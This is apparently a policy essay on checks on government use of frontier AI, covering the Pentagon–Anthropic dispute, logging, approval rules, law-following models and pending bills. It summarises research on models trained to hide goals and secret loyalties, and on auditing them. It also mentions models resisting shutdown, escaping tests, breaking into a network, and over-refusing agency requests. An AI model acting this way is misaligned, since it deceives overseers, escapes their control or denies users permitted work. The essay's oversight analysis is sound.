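The Hatch Act of 1939 is the closest existing US law to the ban on partisan use that Forethought recommends. It restricts political activity by federal employees but exempts the president and vice president. In 2019 the office that enforces it recommended that Trump dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations, and he refused. A similar ban on partisan use of AI would be weakest against the president and those close to him, who have the most to gain from such use.

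Banning particular tasks would help, in addition to punishing misuse afterwards, because software can block those tasks. The banned tasks might include targeting voters, writing campaign material, and investigating named candidates, legislators or judges without a court's approval. A ban on seeking "political advantage" would be too broad, because White House staff legitimately negotiate with legislators and explain policy to the public.

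### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms were a limit of this kind, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove them.

#### The terms and the ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not at first consider these terms a security risk, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

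In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its usage limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

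Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. But the Justice Department later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

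#### Each side's reasons

The administration argued that control of military operations belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

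Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also feared that the company might disable or alter Claude during fighting. He said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. He objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the deadline that the company did not object to that use.

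Anthropic argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the two limits would barely have restricted it, so its main objection was to a company having any say. That objection is reasonable, because a company that grants exceptions by phone has a role in military operations that voters never gave it. But allowing "all lawful uses" lets the executive's own lawyers decide what is lawful unless a case reaches a court, and cases about secret surveillance seldom do.

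The claim that Anthropic might sabotage its models was much weaker. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is deployed on Pentagon systems. The government later argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Michael himself emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

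#### The court rulings

There were two cases because the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The courts reached opposite results. The table draws on Lin's order, the history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Stanciuc's (2026) account of the appeal, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

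| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defence procurement law passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
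| Whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk | No, because the law concerns covert sabotage | Yes, with "ample support" |

The judges disagreed partly because they applied different statutes, but also because they had different views of the Pentagon's motive and how far to trust its judgement. Lin noted that the entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, although Pentagon rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth's letters to congressional committees lacked the legally required discussion of milder measures, and Congress did not ask for more information.

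The appeals court gave more weight to the risk that Claude would fail to do what the military needed. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

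#### Other suppliers and the position in December

By early May, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google to use their models in classified systems, where Claude had been the only AI tool allowed (Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026)). Hegseth's January memo suggests that these contracts allow any lawful use. OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, but Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026)).

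On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Vincent reported on 21 October that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore still stands, although Lin ruled the other designation unlawful.

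Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not make the Pentagon accept its limits, because Lin confirmed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier. The company was able to refuse in public, and its refusal alerted legislators and voters. But it estimated that the government's measures, if reinstated, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and few suppliers would take that risk over a contract term.

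Lin also found that the limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an official had broken the limits, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

### Records that more than one body reviews

Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security agencies, gives each prompt a risk score, but the scoring tool cannot stop a request. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so only the people who might misuse the model hold the evidence of misuse.

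A better system would record who used the model, for which office and stated purpose, and whether anyone had removed safeguards. It would encrypt the prompts and answers, and reviewers would open them only if something looked suspicious or the record came up in a random sample. Copies would go at once to two bodies, such as the agency's inspector general and a technical body that answers to the legislature. Either body should be able to open a record alone, so that a president who controls one cannot block the other, but deleting a record should require both to agree.

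Random samples are good at finding a sustained campaign and bad at finding a single misuse. Suppose reviewers read 1% of all records and recognise every improper request they see. If an office makes *n* improper requests, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If reviewers read a random 1% of the records, they have an 87% chance of seeing at least one improper request when there are 200, but only an 18% chance when there are 20. Reviewers should therefore read every record in a few categories, such as requests that name a legislator or judge.

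Whoever runs the servers can turn off logging. An agency with its own copy of the weights could also run a second copy without logging. Reviewers could check for this by comparing the computing power the agency used with the work recorded in its logs, although they might miss a small hidden operation.

Intelligence agencies can fairly object that such an archive would be valuable to foreign spies. Encryption and separate storage reduce that risk but don't eliminate it. A drafter might let agencies keep the most sensitive prompts only on their own systems, provided the outside reviewers immediately receive a digital fingerprint of each one. If anyone later altered or deleted a prompt, the agency's records would no longer match the fingerprints.

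### Approval by several people

Requiring approval for certain uses can stop a dangerous one before it begins, whereas records help after the fact. The requirement might apply to advanced hacking, running a model without safeguards, or starting an unusually large number of copies. Forethought proposes a related limit for armed forces, under which no single person could direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

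How the rule combines approvers' votes matters more than the number of approvers. In a hypothetical case, each approver has a 30% chance of refusing an improper request and a 10% chance of being unavailable in an emergency.

| Rule | Improper requests stopped | Emergencies in which enough approvers are available |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 30% | 90% |
| All three must approve | 66% | 73% |
| Any two of three must approve | 22% | 97% |

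Agencies will like the two-of-three rule because it rarely delays urgent work. But it stops fewer improper requests than a single approver does, because an official whom one approver refuses can still ask the other two. A drafter could instead require all three to approve and appoint a deputy for each. A deputy could act only if the approver was unreachable, not if the approver had refused.

The dispute over Anthropic's proposed phone calls suggests that the developer should not be one of the approvers for military operations. A judge or an official outside the chain of command would have a better claim to that role. Approvers could also clear a category of operations in advance, so commanders would not need to call anyone during a battle.

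Whoever issues the approvers' credentials can get around this limit by giving them all to loyal people, so someone outside the office that makes the requests should issue them.

### More than one supplier

Forethought wants armed forces to buy AI from several companies, to avoid the dependence on one supplier that a centralised project would create. If seven suppliers each ran an equal share of the Pentagon's systems, a bad model from one supplier would affect about a seventh of those systems. The Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies in 2026, but some of them are better known for chips or cloud computing, so it may have fewer than seven independent frontier models.

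Having many suppliers also makes it easier for the government to replace one that refuses. Suppose each company has a 70% chance of refusing an improper use and decides independently. The government needs only one willing company, so the chance that all of them refuse falls quickly:

- With one supplier, it is 70%.
- With three suppliers, it is 0.7³, or 34%.
- With seven suppliers, it is 0.7⁷, or 8%.

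Hegseth made the same point when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. A drafter can keep the security benefit of having several suppliers by putting identical limits in every contract, so that officials gain nothing by switching. Without a requirement for identical limits, procurement officials can end supplier diversity by giving all the sensitive work to the most compliant company. MeriTalk describes several bills that would write limits on military AI into law.

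### Models that refuse unlawful orders

A limit built into the model itself would apply wherever the model was used and would not depend on anyone watching. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would serve the official using it but refuse to do anything illegal, unlike what the paper calls "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their users without regard for the law.

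Earlier scholars imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this translation is no longer necessary because modern models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. Developers could therefore train a model to respect laws that are hard to write as code.

#### What such a model would refuse

These examples apply the idea to orders that a president's staff might give.

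| Order | Likely response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Break into an opposition senator's email | Refuse | Hacking without legal authority is a crime |
| Help an agency defy a judge's order to release a detainee | Refuse | The order is binding unless a court suspends it |
| List emergency powers that no president has used | Comply | Legal research is lawful, whatever the motive |
| Buy protesters' location data from a broker and analyse it | Possibly comply | Courts have not settled whether agencies need a warrant for data they can buy |
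| Find minor offences by the president's opponents | Unclear | Each case might be valid, but choosing targets for their politics might not be |

Like any rule against unlawful use, such a model would do little to stop backsliding. It might also allow forms of surveillance that Anthropic barred in its contract to set a stricter limit than existing law.

Gaps in the law are another weakness. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but managers argue these would harm productivity. If no law forbade it, the system would obey an order to give the next model a secret loyalty. Forethought therefore wants models that do AI research to refuse such orders even when they are legal.

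#### When branches disagree about the law

Developers who train a model to follow the law have to decide whose interpretation it should use. Executive agencies treat opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel as binding, so the office is the obvious choice for a model they use, but it works for the president. In August 2002 it defined torture so narrowly that the CIA could use harsh methods to interrogate detainees. A model trained to accept the office's opinions would have helped with those interrogations for almost two years, until Jack Goldsmith, who then ran the office, withdrew the opinion in 2004.

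Letting the model rely on its own reading of the law would avoid that problem but would give great influence to the company that trained it. Following the courts is more defensible because they have the authority to settle such disputes, but they take time and sometimes contradict one another. For example, a procurement officer might have asked a model in October 2026 to exclude Claude from a military contract. By then, a court in California had rejected Anthropic's designation under one law, while the D.C. Circuit had upheld its exclusion under another, passed in 2018. A careful model could draft a notice that relied only on the 2018 law, as a careful lawyer would.

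The model could do so only if it had access to the September ruling. As the Northern District of California found, a deployed Claude model does not change until the developer trains a replacement, so somebody has to supply it with recent decisions. An agency that controlled what the model received could leave out rulings it disliked. A drafter could require the courts to publish an authenticated feed of their decisions and require agencies to use it.

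Many questions will still have no clear answer. A workable rule might be:

1. Follow any court order that applies, unless a higher court has suspended it.
2. If the law is unsettled and the action is easy to reverse, carry it out and record the doubt.
3. If the law is unsettled and the action is irreversible or directed at another branch of government, stop until a judge or another named official outside the executive has decided.

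#### Why some oppose letting a model judge an order

Some critics say a model has no right to overrule an elected leader. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks. Neither was discussing O'Keefe's proposal, but their reasoning would also apply to a refusal a company trained into its model.

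Defenders of law-following AI can reply that soldiers and civil servants already have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, and nobody calls this a veto. A president who promises to use a model only lawfully should also have little objection to a model that refuses unlawful requests. The main disagreement is over who decides what is lawful.

The objection is more serious than this reply suggests. When one official refuses a task after misreading the law, a colleague can usually do it, but a model with the same misunderstanding would refuse in every office at once. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but during a war or an epidemic even a short delay could lead to deaths. Agencies would need a quick way to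 appeal a refusal, and the person who decides the appeal should not work for the official who gave the order.

Other critics, including Rozenshtein, doubt that the training would work reliably. A user might also divide an illegal plan into tasks that each look innocent, asking the model to find a network's weak points in one request, write a program in another and schedule it to run in a third. A model that saw only one of these requests would have little reason to refuse, so its developer would need to let it see related requests.

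The developer, or an agency that has the weights, can retrain a model so that it no longer follows the law. An official can also choose a model that was never trained to follow it. Forethought argues that a leader could remove many safeguards but could not unilaterally remove technically enforced terms of service. The claim about terms of service is true only while someone outside the leader's control runs the model.

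### Looking for hidden loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty might refuse illegal orders in every test and still make an exception for one person. According to a summary by the Foundation for American Innovation, a report on AI integrity by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes secret loyalties from two other kinds of hidden objective. These are backdoors, which make a model take a covert action when a particular condition appears, and systematic ideological bias.

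Bias is the easiest to look for. Testers can ask the same question about two politicians, changing only the names, and compare hundreds of pairs of answers. Thousands of tests can miss a backdoor if none includes its trigger. A secret loyalty may appear only when the stakes are high. The foundation imagines a model that overlooks intelligence incriminating the person it favours. Testers could check for this by inserting invented evidence against different officials and seeing which evidence the model overlooks.

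#### The 2025 auditing experiment

Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden goal without being told what it was. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They invented 52 flaws, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and trained the model not to admit its goal. The goal was harmless, but looking for it resembled looking for a secret loyalty, because one hidden goal caused odd behavior in many unrelated situations.

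Four teams then investigated the model for up to three days. The three that had its weights and training data found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not.

When the successful teams noticed a strange answer, they could look for its cause by searching the training data for related text, which described the invented flaws. Access to the weights also let them use sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. Some of these patterns were active on text about flaws in reward models, so the auditors knew what to search for. The team without access to the training data or weights saw only the answers of a model trained to conceal its goal, and had no good way to connect a strange recipe with a strange piece of code.

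The experiment is good evidence that deep access helps, but it involved only four teams, one of which had limited access. The other three had both weights and data, so their success does not show which mattered more. A developer could also make the search harder by deleting the revealing documents before an audit, so an access rule should require developers to preserve their training data and prove that it matches the model they deployed.

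#### Later results

Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents that audit other models. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reported that a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42%. Automated audits could make frequent checks affordable, but an agency would learn little from an audit that found nothing.

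*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, covers a wider range of cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and do not disclose it when asked. Some of the models are secretly loyal to a country's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an automated auditor different tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. The tools that helped most used other AI models to generate many varied questions. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the auditor did best without them. Some that worked well in isolation did not help the auditor.

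This complicates the lesson of the 2025 experiment. Well-chosen questions can reveal a hidden behaviour, so a body with only ordinary access to a model can still do useful work. The result may also reflect that automated auditor's poor use of evidence from a model's internals, which skilled people had used successfully. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an audit's success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour, and that models trained more strongly to conceal it were harder to audit. Anyone who planted a loyalty in a government model would presumably try to hide it as well as possible.

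A drafter should require that auditors looking for hidden loyalties get the weights and training data and question the model extensively. More than one team should work independently, with at least one outside the executive. Every new version needs its own audit, and the auditors should publish a fingerprint of the weights they examined so that others can confirm that the agency runs the same model. A developer can still block an audit by withholding data, and an executive agency can hide the result by classifying it. Even a clean result leaves some doubt, because researchers know how often auditors find loyalties planted as a test, but not how many real ones they have missed.

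## Setting legal limits, court review and expiry dates

Limits on official use are only slightly safer in a contract than in an executive order, because the agency and the company can amend the contract without anyone else's approval. Usage limits, logs and audits will outlast the officials they restrain only if a statute requires them, a court can enforce them, and emergency powers end on set dates.

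### Who can sue

A company can challenge a formal order in court. If it agrees to an informal request from officials, it has little reason to sue, and perhaps no one else has the right to.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on government pressure on social media platforms during the pandemic, shows how hard it can be to challenge such pressure in court. Two states and five users had sued dozens of officials and agencies. To have standing, they had to show that the officials had probably injured them, or soon would, and that a court order could help. Six justices found that they had not. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, so the users could not trace a particular removal to a particular official. The three dissenters thought one user had shown enough, and feared that officials would learn to apply pressure more subtly.

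People usually notice when a platform removes their post, but they may never learn that a company delayed or altered a frontier model at an official's request. Even if they find out, the company might have done the same without the request. OpenAI, for example, had its own safety reasons for releasing GPT-5.6 in stages.

Better evidence can change the result. In *NRA v. Vullo*, decided a month before *Murthy*, the Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator. The association could describe a meeting at which she allegedly offered an insurer leniency if it cut ties with gun groups. A law that required officials to record their requests to AI companies would create such evidence. It might also help plaintiffs establish standing. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court let voters sue over information that they said a statute required a political group to disclose,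 because being denied it was itself an injury.

Formal orders can be hard to challenge too. The 2018 export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law on court review of agencies, leaving mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers. Many decisions are also private. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent private letters restricting chip exports to China, often before issuing a public rule. A short restriction may also end before a judge rules on it, and courts often dismiss cases about orders that are no longer in force, though they make exceptions for brief actions that are likely to recur.

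The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asks in a client note (DWT (2026)) whether officials might use the June order's early-access review to win concessions from developers. It also points out that a classified threshold could let officials widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

### The senators' nine questions as a checklist

In a letter sent on 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration nine questions about restrictions on AI models. The table, based on the text from Senator Schiff's office, pairs each question with a clause that would settle it in advance.

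| Subject | What the senators asked | Possible clause |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | How does the administration decide that a model is risky enough to restrict? | Officials publish the standards before applying them and keep only the test itself secret |
| Legal authority | Which laws does it rely on, including for foreign nationals inside the United States? | Each order names its statute |
| Decision-makers | Which agencies and officials assess models and decide? | One named official signs, after a different agency has assessed the evidence |
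| Outside experts | Can independent experts help to design the tests? | The legislature's technical body and cleared outside experts take part |
| Appeal | Do companies get notice, a chance to submit evidence, deadlines and an appeal? | The company sees the reasons and can reach a judge within days |
| Lifting restrictions | How do officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability? | Each order lists what the company must fix, and ends once it has |
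| Requested changes | What authority supports changes that officials request, even informally, and who records them? | Officials write down every request and send a copy to the legislature within a week |
| Continuity | How will customers, allies and key infrastructure keep their access? | Officials choose the narrowest restriction that works, and give notice when they safely can |
| Strategic effects | Do restrictions push users towards Chinese models? | Officials publish an assessment within 90 days |

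The clause on requested changes would do the most to limit executive power. The senators asked about requests backed by the prospect of export controls, and how officials would document them under federal records law. These records would help a court tell a company's own decision from one made under pressure.

Continuous access matters most to people who cannot vote in the country that controls the model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models in June without warning or contractual remedy. It recommends that such countries negotiate guarantees of access. A US statute could support these guarantees by requiring officials to consider allied users before restricting a model.

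The evidence on strategic effects is thinner. The senators reported that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, but share prices rise for many reasons. Their other example is more persuasive, though it involved a US model's safeguards and not a government cutoff. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the victim investigated with a Chinese model because a US model refused too many of its requests.

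All nine questions are about restrictions on companies and their customers, not what officials do with a model. A drafter should add a tenth question about which offices may use a model before its release, for what purposes, and who outside the executive reads the logs.

#### Answers and follow-up letters

The senators' 30-day deadline passed in early September, and a month later other senators were still pressing the administration for similar information. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department had partly addressed the question of standards before the August letter. He told Congress in July that the restrictions were a step towards objective, government-wide standards, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). The administration then finished its framework and kept it secret.

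Two other Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, wrote on 28 September and again on 5 October. The second letter set a deadline of 19 October, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. They asked for records of meetings with companies, drafts of the June order, and a 31-item questionnaire that the National Cyber Director's office had reportedly sent to industry. They also asked what happens when a model fails its tests.

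Citing press reports, the two senators wrote that a May draft would have required a 60-day government assessment, followed by 75 days of testing with limited users, and would have let the government block a model. The plan reportedly became voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. If this is right, private conversations led the government to drop the proposed veto within weeks, and could lead it to bring the veto back.

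Concern about the process was bipartisan. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI* describes a letter in which Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, and Republican Mike Rounds urged the administration to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cybersecurity. They wrote to Jay Clayton, who chairs the new White House task force, and science adviser Michael Kratsios.

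### The two bills before Congress

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026 would give officials a formal power to stop a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*.

| | Obernolte's bill | Lieu's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA |
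| What justifies an order | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths |
| When an order ends | A provisional order after 45 days at most; a final order after 90 days, but renewable | No fixed date |
| Notice to Congress | Within 3 days | A report, with no deadline |
| Appeal to the department | A hearing and decision within 30 days of the company's application | A petition within 48 hours; no answer within 5 days counts as a refusal |
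| Court review | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | The company has 60 days to ask an appeals court |

#### Obernolte's bill

The FRONTIER Act would regulate companies in ordinary times as well as in emergencies. Large developers would publish safety plans, hire auditors and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The largest would also pay licensed private assessors to check whether their safeguards were adequate, including for models they use only internally. State attorneys general who opted in would receive incident reports and could sue companies. A president cannot dismiss these attorneys general, though the information they received would cover the conduct of companies and not of officials. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties of this kind, which might displace parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

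The bill's exclusivity clause is its most valuable limit on the executive. No official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure. Any such action taken outside that procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might cover informal requests.

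The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the three state laws do, as large-scale death, injury or damage from a single incident. A president who cited a different reason, such as espionage or foreign policy, could argue that the bill's exclusivity clause did not apply. Only the developer could sue under the bill, so if a company agreed to a request, everyone else would be in the same position as the users in *Murthy*.

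The bill also has a gap in court review. The Commerce Secretary would choose the officer who hears the company's appeal, and courts could not hear an ordinary legal challenge to a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A company could therefore lose its main product for 45 days before any judge examined the evidence.

#### Lieu's bill

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. Officials could act only after an incident, and the jailbreak that led to the June letter would probably not qualify as one. But the bill does not forbid officials to use other laws, so the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter even if the bill had been law.

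The power to suspend users needs a tighter limit. After an incident, the secretary could order a company to suspend a user officials had identified as a risk. The order would have to be proportionate, but the bill does not require a judge to approve the choice of user, and the order would have no end date. An official could abuse this power to cut off an opponent's access during a real emergency.

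#### Status

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed Obernolte's bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee vote that month and new rules to stop models escaping from tests. On 17 September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

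### Oversight, legislation or waiting for the courts

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), updated in October, sets out three options for Congress without recommending one. Congress could investigate the extent of the Pentagon's power to label a company a supply-chain risk. It could pass laws regulating sensitive uses of AI, such as public surveillance, and AI more generally. Or it could wait for a settlement or further court rulings.

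Waiting for the courts has some merit in the Pentagon dispute, where judges are already interpreting existing statutes. It would work badly for restrictions like those in June, which can end before a court reviews them. A ruling would also settle only whether officials had broken current law, and Congress might want to change that law. Legislators can investigate and draft at the same time. MeriTalk reports that one bill, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance. That would put one of Anthropic's two contract limits into law.

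The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models. Any restriction would require disclosure and court review, and Congress might be able to override it. The think tank wants these protections to apply whatever legal authority the president uses, which would close the main gap in Obernolte's exclusivity clause.

A congressional override would be a limited check on the executive, because the president could veto it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote that never goes to the president, so an override would have to be a new law. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to reach the two-thirds needed to overturn the veto.

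If a restriction expires automatically unless Congress approves it, the president needs a majority in both chambers to keep it. If Congress has to override a veto to end the restriction, 34 senators are enough to protect it. Expiry dates have forced decisions before. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The programme continued for two years, until the law behind it expired on 1 June 2015. The next day, Congress passed a replacement that ended bulk collection.

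### A separate rule for emergencies

Some threats will not wait for a hearing. A company might discover that thieves are copying its weights, or an agency might need an unreleased model to stop a cyberattack on hospitals. A rule without an emergency power would tempt officials to stretch some other law, as the Commerce Department arguably did in June. A workable power might have four steps:

1. A named official may restrict a model, or approve an otherwise forbidden defensive use, after writing down the reasons.
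2. Within three days, the official sends those reasons to legislators from all major parties.
3. Within seven days, a judge who can see the secret evidence decides whether the measure may continue.
4. The measure ends after 14 days. The judge can extend it once, to 30 days, and after that it needs a vote of the legislature.

The third step has a precedent in surveillance law. The US attorney general can approve urgent foreign-intelligence surveillance before a judge has seen the request, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The Chief Justice chooses that court's members from sitting federal judges, whom a president cannot dismiss.

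The surveillance court also has a weakness, because it usually hears only the government's side. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. An AI court should therefore hear from the company, and also from an independent lawyer with a security clearance when the evidence is too secret to show the company. Obernolte's bill instead requires the secretary to show the company everything the department relied on. That is fairer to the company, but the bill has no procedure to follow if officials refuse to reveal an intelligence source.

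The time limits should apply to officials' own use of a model as strictly as to restrictions on others. Otherwise, an agency that received an unsafeguarded model to stop one attack might keep it. Credentials that stop working on the expiry date would be safer than requiring the agency to give up access.

### The eighteen days of June under these clauses

The restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted from 12 to 30 June. The table applies the proposed clauses to that period and to OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6.

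| Clause | What happened | What would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason | Anthropic could have answered the evidence on the first day |
| Notice to legislators within 3 days | Rounds had received no briefing on the reasoning by 16 June | Both parties would have had the reasons by 15 June |
| A judge's decision within 7 days | One company sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later | A judge would have ruled by 19 June |
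| Narrowest restriction | Both models went offline for everyone | Officials would have had to consider blocking only the risky requests |
| Conditions tied to the stated risk | Anthropic accepted duties covering future models | Its obligations would have ended once it had fixed the jailbreak |
| Expiry after 14 days | The controls lasted 18 days | They would have ended on 26 June unless the judge extended them |
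| Record of requests | OpenAI limited its launch without a public order | Legislators would have had the request and the reasons for it |

Expiry alone would have ended the controls only four days early. Written reasons and a quick hearing would have mattered more, because they would have tested the government's evidence while the models were still offline. The law also has to cover requests as well as formal orders, because the clause on requests is the only one in the table that would clearly have applied to the GPT-5.6 case.

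Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would have received notice by 15 June, but all eighteen days would have fallen within the 45-day provisional period. Anthropic could have brought a constitutional claim but not an ordinary legal challenge. The bill requires the department to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders, so the public might not have seen an official document until the partial reopening on 26 June.

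The bill's definition of risk would have helped Anthropic more, because it counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". Anthropic's finding that less capable models could reproduce the demonstrated exploit would have been directly relevant to that condition. The government could still have argued that a broader jailbreak was imminent, but it would have had to do so in writing.

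### Objections to a statute

#### Congress is too slow

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in one summer without reaching the House floor, while a new frontier model can appear every few months. Technical definitions written into law may also become outdated. Obernolte's bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models below the threshold, the bill would not cover them.

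A statute can set the procedure and leave technical thresholds to regulations, so that officials can raise or lower them. Duties to give reasons, notify legislators and go before a judge do not become outdated when a new model appears. Until such a statute passes, Congress could attach some of these duties to the annual funding of the agencies that test models.

#### A statute would entrench state control

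A stronger objection is that Obernolte's bill would strengthen the executive's legal authority. The June letter rested on a doubtful reading of export law, which a court might have rejected. The bill would clearly authorise the Commerce Secretary to stop even a company's internal use of a model, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could face up to ten years in prison. A future president might value this power and find ways around its limits.

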